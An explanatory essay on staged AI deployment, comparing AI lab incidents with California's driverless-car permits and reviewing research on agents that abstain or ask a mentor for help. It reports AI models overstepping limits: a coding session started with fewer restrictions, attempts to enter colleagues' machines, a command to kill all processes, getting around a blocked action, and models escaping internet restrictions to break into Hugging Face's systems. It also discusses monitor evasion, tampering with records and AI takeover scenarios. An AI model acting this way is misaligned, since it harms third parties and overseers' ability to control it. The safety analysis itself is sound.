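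It describes three incidents. In the first, the model started a second coding session with fewer restrictions than the job required. In the second, it noticed that a resource had disappeared, began to look around on other machines, and tried without success or good reason to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it got stuck and issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. Whether all three count as minor is partly a matter of judgement. The third did no damage only because the command failed, and the second resembles a contractor trying the doors of colleagues' offices, which an employer would probably want explained.

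The replay is also rather weak evidence for other reasons. OpenAI gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether "considerably more" means a rise from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 95%. It also warns that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour may therefore reflect chance rather than the new training. OpenAI had also used what it learned from these same kinds of failure to build the safeguards. The kidney team in Toronto was in a similar position after its repair, and it then tested the network on new patients.

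The live use since then is the closest thing here to a test on new cases. OpenAI restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the record comes largely from the monitoring being tested, so it could omit failures that the monitoring missed. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards during those weeks to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the record doesn't describe a single fixed system.

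OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, and to some extent it is. The company found that when models improved on the tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in live use, which suggests that the company learned something general from the incidents. But both failures it describes in detail happened on benchmark-style tasks, where the model was trying to get a good result on a set problem. A longer test in a better-sealed copy of the same environment might have exposed them without any live use. OpenAI would presumably reply that nobody knew to build that test until the model's failures showed the need for it.

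### Who is exposed, and who decides

OpenAI closed the contest submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of these came from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Opus 4.7 read the entry, built on its method and gave credit. No one was hurt, and the contest gained a good idea, but OpenAI could not take back what its model had published, even by switching the model off.

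The main objection to learning from limited use is that it can harm people who never agreed to take part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models got past restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Toronto hospital could do without each patient's consent partly because its silent trial left care unchanged. A company that lets a system act can't justify skipping consent that way, and the people its mistakes affect may not even know that a trial is going on.

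The second half of the objection is that the developer judges its own pause. OpenAI decided when to stop its long-running model, which of the missed actions were minor and when the model could return. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also made its own decision to pause some training in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and test results on its Astra model, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI wanted the long-running model back in use, and everyone with a formal say was part of the company, though this doesn't mean that it judged badly.

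Defenders answer the objection about exposure by saying that somebody always has to be first. A fault that tests cannot find will reach people whenever the system goes live, and it will do less damage if only a few people are exposed and someone is watching. This is a good answer when the limited stage really is limited, but it doesn't help much with the Hugging Face case, where the models were supposed to have no contact with outsiders at all. The obvious answer to the objection about who decides is to have someone other than the developer decide, as California has done with driverless cars for years.

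### Driverless cars in California

A driverless car has to do some of its learning in real traffic, among drivers and pedestrians who have not agreed to take part. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) therefore requires a permit for each stage. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the current rules, which date from 28 April 2026. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, and only then may apply to run a commercial service. Unlike a system in a silent trial, the car acts from the first day, but at first a person in the car can overrule it.

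Each of the two testing stages has a minimum distance:

| Type of vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Miles without one | Total before commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Light-duty vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Heavy-duty truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures for low-speed vehicles come from the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Another law firm, Covington (2026), adds that a heavy truck must drive 200,000 of its million miles in California. Heavy trucks could not get any permit before these rules.

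California is the only state with a mileage condition, and it is modest for ordinary cars. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover the required 50,000 miles in ten days. Sidley cites research which found that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. The required distance is therefore too short to show that a car rarely kills people, but it can expose faults that occur every few thousand miles, such as stopping abruptly in traffic, while there is still someone at the wheel or the fleet is still small.

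The DMV requires manufacturers to submit a safety case as well as complete test miles. This is the same kind of written argument that the British chest X-ray project prepared, and it must include evidence on at least 14 topics. Under a January draft of the testing rules (California DMV, 2026), the manufacturer would have to explain, among other things, how its tests cover dangerous situations that it has not yet identified. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a safety case for an AI model cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The same concern applies to cars, and is a reason to want road miles as well. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill still pending in Congress in May 2026, would give safety cases more weight. States could not keep out an automated driving system if its maker had developed one.

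Before it allows commercial service, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules do not define the phrase, so final approval depends on the regulator's judgement, just as OpenAI's depends on its leaders' judgement, though the DMV does not profit from the service. Covington also notes that a manufacturer must get its permit modified if it changes any of seven things, from the level of automation to the days on which the cars run, and that each modification requires more mileage and paperwork. Companies will find this slow, but it fits the purpose of the stages, because the miles one system has driven are poor evidence about a different one.

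The law offers compensation to the people exposed to the risk, but it doesn't let them choose whether to be exposed. The California DMV requires makers seeking to enter commercial service to show that they can pay for deaths, injuries and damage their vehicles cause. The January draft sets the amount at $5 million for the testing stages.

### The Cruise suspension

The best-known case of withdrawal came under the earlier rules and involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023), a trade association news item, reports that the DMV had allowed the company 300 driverless cars there and halved the number in August 2023 after one collided with a fire truck.

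On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which hit them too. The car then dragged the victim 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds: the vehicles were not safe for the public, the company had misrepresented safety information, its conduct made the testing an unreasonable risk, and public safety required an immediate suspension. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise said it had shared the material promptly.

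Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. In effect, the DMV moved it back to the first stage, with no fixed end date, and told the company what it would have to do to reapply. The permits made this rollback easy to carry out because an earlier stage already existed with its own rules. Cruise went further and stopped its driverless service across the United States.

The case gives mixed support for the method. A regulator with no stake in the service withdrew it while the fleet was small. But the first response, halving the fleet, didn't change how a car behaves after hitting someone, and a pedestrian suffered serious injuries before anyone discovered the fault in that behavior. The suspension came 22 days after the collision, and the regulator relied on the company it was judging for some of its evidence. The 2026 rules give the DMV more information of its own. Police officers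 can report a driverless car's traffic violations, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. Manufacturers must also report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. If a problem appears, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather in which it runs, rather than choose between a full permit and none.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

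California's approach is harder to copy for AI models in internal use, because almost nobody outside the company can see what the models do, whereas police can at least see a car in traffic. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in the company's offices.

Outside evaluators have so far carried out two embedded assessments at the largest developers. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. In July and August, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or look directly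 at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to such assessments. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) mentions a further pilot that Apollo Research, another evaluator, has announced with OpenAI.

Evaluators who need a company's permission to test its system have a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the same worry about staged releases, where testers may fear losing early access if they publish something unflattering. It suggested that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose the testers. Charnock and colleagues would instead use a contract that sets the terms of access in advance. Under the contract,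 evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company could remove sensitive information but not criticism. Serious concerns would go to the company's board, or to a government body if the company failed to act on them.

Such evaluators could tell the public that a company had resumed too early, but unlike the DMV, they could not suspend anything themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is not asking for that power. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now arise during development, but says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. An Illinois law, SB 315, does require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. A company whose framework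 made it easy to resume after a pause could probably still pass the audit.

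## The case for systems that hold back by design

The limits described so far come from outside the system. GitHub's software skips an agent's writes, California decides where a car may drive, and OpenAI's monitor stops a session. Such limits can fail, as when OpenAI's long-running model found a way around a blocked action. Some researchers would rather build the restraint into the system, so that it stops or asks for help when it can't tell whether an action is safe.

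Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. With escalation, the agent decides to stop because its confidence is low, the inputs contradict each other or the case is outside its remit. A refund agent with a checkpoint might wait for a clerk to review every refund over $500. With escalation, it could also stop at a $30 refund because the name on the order doesn't match the card. Escalation suits work whose difficult cases nobody can list beforehand, but the agent has to recognise those cases when they arrive.

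### Learning to say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out the KWIK framework, for a learner that may decline to answer but may not be wrong. The learner starts with a list of possible rules. An adversary picks one as the true rule and then asks questions one at a time, and the learner either answers or says "I don't know". If any answer is more than ε from the truth, the whole run fails, and the chance of a failed run must be no more than δ. When the learner says "I don't know", it observes the correct answer, sometimes with noise, and can learn from it. It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and the limit depends on ε, δ and the list of rules, but not on the length of the run. Without that limit, a learner could satisfy the definition by never answering.

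One of their examples is a bar with a fixed group of regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether each evening's group will fight, without knowing who the two are. It keeps every pair of names that fits the evidence so far and answers only if all the pairs lead to the same prediction. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees what happens and removes the pairs that were wrong. This removes at least one pair each time. Ten regulars make 90 possible pairs, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, even though 1,024 different groups could turn up. The guarantee holds even when an adversary picks the questions, so it would cover a refund agent whose customers study it and bring the cases most likely to fool it, as long as the true rule is among those the agent considers.

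A ban on mistakes can force a learner to abstain very often. Suppose exactly one of a million discount codes is fraudulent. A learner that may make mistakes can call every code valid and be wrong only once. A KWIK learner must say "I don't know" to every new code until the bad one appears, possibly 999,999 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce abstentions. For a list of 5,000 rules, a learner that may make no mistakes can need 4,999 abstentions, but one that may make a single mistake needs only about 100. It goes with the majority when few of the remaining rules disagree, and abstains when the split is closer. If the majority is wrong, the learner can discard most of its list. A shop could accept a mistake on a $40 refund, but not on a command that deletes its customer records.

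KWIK also doesn't specify what a system should do when it doesn't know. Li and colleagues developed it for learners that explore. In their navigation example, a learner that doesn't know a road's cost provisionally assumes it is zero and tries the road. That is a sensible way to find the lowest-cost route, but an agent that tries a delete command to learn what it does could delete something important, so a cautious agent needs someone to ask.

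### Asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case and hands some decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent has many models of how the world might work, each weighted by its probability given everything observed so far. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, then picks the plan whose lowest predicted reward is highest.

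Before acting, the agent also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst case is zero no matter what the agent does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and its chance of asking at any given step falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem about events that have never happened. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), the agent never causes such an event for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose. Here w is the weight the agent initially gave the true model of the world, and c × w is the weight it initially gave an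 otherwise identical model in which all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this second model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account and avoids the event. Designers do not have to describe the event, which is useful because they rarely know in advance how a system will fail.

The theorem holds only if the true world is among the agent's models and the mentor's actual policy is among its models of the mentor. Real rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, and a computer must be able to tell, within set limits on time and memory, whether the event has occurred. β may also have to be very high. If w is 1% and c is 10%, an agent with β at 95% has no guarantee, because the formula gives a number below zero. To reduce the chance of a first disaster to 1%, β would have to be 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter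 point out that an initial period in which the mentor takes every action would raise w, which is a mathematical reason for having an agent watch before it acts. But their agent as defined is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models, so nobody can run it with more complex ones.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid those calculations by relying on similarity between cases. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The agent's action at each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from what the mentor does when asked. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

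Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. More exactly, the loss of safety is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two cases. They prove that even under this assumption, if an algorithm asks the mentor on an ever smaller share of steps, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the cases into many small sections and makes the right action in each one independent of the others, so the agent can't ask enough questions to cover them all.

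The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that a learner could master in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The family must have either finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with cases that are not too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how complicated the family's patterns can be. Under these assumptions, the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both approach zero as the number of steps grows. The algorithm occasionally asks the mentor at random and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the answers. On other steps, it picks a candidate policy and checks the action it recommends. The agent takes that action if the mentor has taken it in a close enough case, and otherwise asks the mentor.

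The guarantee takes effect slowly. Over T steps, with n numbers describing each case, the upper limit on the number of questions grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), multiplied by some further terms. For a million steps, T to that power is 100,000 when n is one and about 720,000 when n is ten. A refund request probably takes more than ten numbers to describe, though an agent may well ask far fewer questions than the limit allows.

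### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that doesn't act at all. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero explain the idea by dividing agency into three parts: what a system can affect, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They want to limit the first two and keep increasing the third.

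One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Training rewards the system for fitting a fixed set of data, never for changing anything in the world. It starts afresh with each question, so it has no memory for carrying a plan over to the next.

Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world through people who believe it. A forecast that a bank will fail could make customers withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system about an imagined world in which its answer has no influence. They would also refuse questions that assume something impossible, because the probability would be undefined, so the system could give any number without being wrong. They do not expect the system to develop goals by accident, but say this needs more research.

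Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, which is the use closest to staged deployment. Before the agent carries out each action, the guardrail considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. A simpler AI system with narrower powers might then take over, or a person might decide what to do next.

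### A worked example

The guardrail needs an estimate of harm that is unlikely to be too low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest imagining a committee whose members each hold a different theory that fits the evidence. If one member is right but we don't know which, the highest of their estimates cannot be too low, though the average may be.

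Suppose an agent wants to delete an old copy of a database to free some space, and may act only if its upper estimate of lasting harm is below 2%. It has three theories:

| Theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Weight at first | Weight after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the copy | 0.1% | 70% | 73.5% |
| Someone may want an old record from it | 1% | 25% | 26.2% |
| Live software still reads it | 30% | 5% | 0.3% |

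The weighted average is about 1.8% at first, so a guardrail that used it would allow the deletion. The cautious version uses the highest estimate among the plausible theories. In this example, a theory is plausible if it has at least 4% of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones. The third theory meets this threshold, so the upper estimate is 30% and the agent has to wait. It then checks the access log and finds that nothing has read the copy for a month. If this result has a probability of 95% under the first two theories and 5% under the third, the third theory's weight drops to 0.3%, too low for it to remain plausible. The upper estimate then falls to 1%, and the agent may delete the copy.

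With a plausibility cutoff of 10% instead of 4%, the agent could have deleted the copy without looking at the log. The cutoff also affects the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays among the plausible ones at every step with a probability of at least 1 minus the ratio of the cutoff to that theory's starting weight. As long as it does, the true chance of harm is no higher than the upper estimate. The guarantee is weakest when the designers thought the true theory unlikely. With the 4% cutoff, the minimum probability is 92% if the true theory started at 50%, but only 20% if it started at 5%.

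One test of the idea used a game in which an agent picks one of ten options up to 25 times, and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. Across 10,000 games, the guardrail's strictest settings rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The loosest settings rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At settings in between, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain average, and sometimes it had both more explosions and less reward. The game was too simple to settle much, and the results don't show that the extra caution is worth the extra computation.

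The test also showed that limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, just as limiting each refund doesn't limit the total refunded. With a 10% limit, many games ended in an explosion even when the guardrail used the true theory, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each add up to a 93% chance of at least one explosion. At the 2% limit in the database example, a hundred independent actions just under the limit would carry a combined risk of about 87%. An agent that works for days would need a far lower limit, or a risk budget for the whole job.

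### What LawZero has built

The 2025 paper proposes that, in the short term, developers adapt existing language models as guardrails. In the long term, they would train Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that imitates people may also pick up their goals. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) described the guardrail as a proposal when LawZero launched. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to other companies' models, and that the nonprofit hopes to work with firms such as Cohere.

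In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate "core components" of Scientist AI at scale, which suggests that the complete system did not yet exist. LawZero has also set out a formal safety case, in which it concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because the honesty that makes the predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. That is an encouraging property in a design, but the safety case can't show how closely a trained network will match the design.

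Cruder forms of restraint are already in use. For example, T-Tech's customer-support software acts alone only when its confidence reaches a set level, though no theorem guarantees that such a level is right.

### How good the mentor has to be

The guarantees for agents that ask for help are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that performs just as well may cause one too. Plaut and colleagues accept this limit and think high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe. Where none exists, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

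The mentor in these models follows one fixed policy and never gets tired. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But the testers were approving an agent's proposals, which Cohen and Hutter consider a different job. They warn that a mentor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same mentor would never stumble into it when acting alone. Their agent therefore lets the mentor choose the action instead of asking for approval. In a shop, the clerk would handle a doubtful refund from the beginning, without seeing a form that the agent had already filled in.

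As the agent asks less often, the mentor should also have more attention for each question. But the remaining questions will be the unusual ones, and the clerk may have no more experience with those than the agent has.

### When the uncertainty is wrong

An agent can hold back only if it detects that it is uncertain. Li and colleagues leave open what a KWIK learner should do when the true rule is not on its list. The rules it has left may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner would then give that answer instead of holding back.

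Similarity is also hard to measure. The Toronto kidney network failed because new images came in a different file format. An agent that compared patients by age and side of the body would have classified those images as familiar and not asked for help. To detect the change, it would have had to compare the images' fine texture, which nobody suspected was important.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a guardrail can estimate its own error and apply a stricter limit when that error is large. They also expect that more computing power would make Scientist AI's estimates more accurate, and therefore safer. This would help with random errors, but it would help less if an agent proposes thousands of actions and carries out whichever ones pass, because those will tend to include actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. The 2024 paper lists among its open problems how to make sure that an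 agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

The same paper does show how caution can help when the evidence is unreliable. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data collected during that time can show which theory is right. A guardrail that used only the more likely theory might let an agent falsify the records. A cautious guardrail keeps both theories and blocks an action if either one predicts harm, so it would block the falsification if the first theory counts tampering as a harm.

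### Whether doing nothing is safe

In the exploding game, an agent with no permitted action simply stopped playing and lost only further reward. In most real jobs, stopping has other consequences. A shop that holds a doubtful refund overnight annoys a customer, but a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane endangers the drivers behind it. An agent moving a database may stop after deleting the old records and before writing the new ones.

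In the database example, suppose the disk is nearly full, and there is a 5% chance that the shop will permanently lose orders if nobody frees space. Before the agent checks the log, its upper estimate of the risk from deleting the copy is 30%, so deleting the copy and doing nothing both exceed the 2% limit. The guardrail checks only actions the agent proposes, so it blocks the deletion but doesn't check the risk of doing nothing, and the disk fills up.

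Excessive caution makes such cases more common. Bengio and colleagues say that some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They also say that nobody has yet found a limit on how much this would hamper an agent. Safin and Balta add that an agent loses its users' trust if it stops too often or gives vague reasons. Users tired of the interruptions may then switch to a less restrained system.

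Cohen and Hutter's agent deals with this better than a simple limit does, because it compares the worst cases of all its options, including waiting. If every option looks as bad as possible, it hands over to the mentor. That works only if the mentor can respond in time. For faster work, designers can have the agent check the whole sequence of steps before it begins, and can order the steps so that it can stop safely after any of them. For example, an agent moving a database would write and verify the new records before deleting the old ones.

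In some jobs, the cautious choice is to act. If the data don't show clearly whether a child in intensive care is deteriorating, a monitor can stay silent or call a nurse. Silence may leave a sick child without help, while an unnecessary call takes a few minutes of the nurse's time. Calling is therefore the better default, unless the calls become so frequent that nurses stop answering them.

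## The case that delaying public release can add to the risk

A company that withholds a new AI model from the public usually keeps using it internally. Its engineers have the model write code, run experiments and help build the next model, while customers use an older one. The delay protects customers for now, but a fault in the new model might end up in its successor. Some researchers believe that AI companies and the US government made the mistake in 2026 of restricting public use while leaving internal use mostly unrestricted.

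### The argument of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI may develop, published the argument in July 2026 as *Beware delaying public deployment*. The author holds the view tentatively and expects that it may change. The essay is mainly about two disasters in which an AI takes control, either to pursue goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group.

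The argument starts from a simplified loop. A company internally uses an AI that can do AI research by itself, and builds a more capable AI with its help. The company then releases the new AI to the public. If the new AI wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company puts it to work internally and the loop repeats.

In *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario, a system called Agent-4 takes over its company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, with goals its developers did not intend. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, at least two years after anyone could have prevented it. Although the disaster follows a public release, the next premise in the argument is that guarding the release comes too late, because the new AI gets its goals from the AI that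 did the research.

The author doubts that the company could simply refuse to release such a system. A system capable of taking over might appear safe in every test, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competitors would pressure the company to sell something so useful. The system might also escape, or someone might steal and release it.

The remaining premise is that delay has downsides. As the gap between internal and public models widens, outsiders have less time to understand what is coming and react to it. Fewer people control the strongest AI. Outside safety researchers must study weaker models and use weaker tools. A company can give selected partners early access, but the author guesses that this misses most of the benefits of a full release.

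The essay concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use, though it does not call for faster AI. For models close to automating AI research, it proposes that companies release each one publicly before using it for their own research.

The argument rests mostly on the premise about inherited goals, which is a conjecture. Engineers who use an AI to write training code still choose the data and the tests, and they can find some of its faults. The AI's influence on the next model becomes hard to check only when it does most of the work, so the strength of the argument depends largely on how much of the research AI now does.

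### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) questions the focus on public release. It points out that cars are crash-tested and toys are tested for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, which would still be worth stealing if the company stopped using the model. An employee could use the AI for a private cause. The AI itself could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it.

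Apollo Research made a similar argument in an earlier primer on internal deployment, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies that argument to the Hugging Face incident. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the company was about to release. Apollo says that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also warns that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training, as the AI Futures Project fears.

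Neither organisation recommends earlier releases. METR regards tests before public release as probably necessary, and would add earlier tests, better security for the weights, monitoring of internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A reader can accept everything METR says about internal danger and still want a slow public release, because that danger exists whether or not the public has the model. The AI Futures Project's argument also depends on the claim that public use would make someone act on the danger, and there is little evidence for that so far beyond the project's own scenario.

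The public hears about unreleased models but can't use them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. People can learn from such news that the models are powerful, but not how a model behaves when it is stuck or what it hides.

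### How far ahead the internal models are

The best outside evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

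The estimate is imprecise. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so the public can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

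If the pace has doubled, a four-month gap between internal and public models now represents as much progress as an eight-month gap did before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow in calendar time as well. He writes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that releasing a model requires a company to build safeguards and interfaces, satisfy its lawyers and train the model for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps it build the next model. A company trying to reach superintelligence first has less and less reason to do this work, and it may also fear that each release will provoke the public or the government.

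Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. One option already under discussion is to keep new frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some people want the companies to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the company accepts at least that part of the argument.

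In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used a METR chart to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. Including the time when Anthropic had to withdraw its public model Fable raises the average to 5.4. It is hard to say what these points mean in practice, but the increase shows that restricting the public model directly widens the gap.

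Two findings suggest that the loop is not yet running by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, although METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google. AI was automating some parts of the research, but people were still involved. The essay's decisive moment, when an AI takes over the research completely, was therefore still ahead in autumn 2026. The speed-up at Anthropic is a reason to settle the rules before that moment comes.

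### The limited releases of 2026

*Beware delaying public deployment* uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos as its main example. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that the preview model was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it cited the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Four months after internal use began, the public still had no access, and the essay judges that it would have been best to release Mythos soon after training.

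That example is weaker than it looks, because on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a less capable model. For most purposes, the public therefore waited about 15 weeks from the start of internal use, and it would have kept access to similar abilities if the government had not stepped in.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the government's role. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the system in its title as de facto licensing. On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its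 two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The AI Futures essay concedes that the export controls may have delayed both internal and public use of Fable. The controls did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. Early access for officials also does little to limit the concentration of power. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials know about the rapid progress, and their secrecy is part of what goes wrong.

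At the end of September, Google said it would release Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts for the time being, so that hackers could not misuse it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). It also gave the US government early access. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The delay lasted about two weeks, and Google reports no significant speed-up of its research, so the delay can't have widened the gap much. It resembles ordinary staged access more than the secrecy that worries the AI Futures Project.

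### What a delay can buy

The people who restricted these models worried that attackers would use them to find and exploit flaws in software. If the maintainers of browsers and operating systems get such a model some weeks before everyone else, they can repair flaws before attackers find them. This advantage is temporary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. On that trend, other developers would have caught up by about November. The delay is useful if the maintainers write the repairs in that time and their customers install them.

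Misuse is also difficult to undo. A company can withdraw a model, but it can't recall a weapon design or stolen medical records that someone has already obtained with it. Staff have at least some chance of noticing and stopping a misaligned model inside the company, but they may never find out that a stranger has misused a public one.

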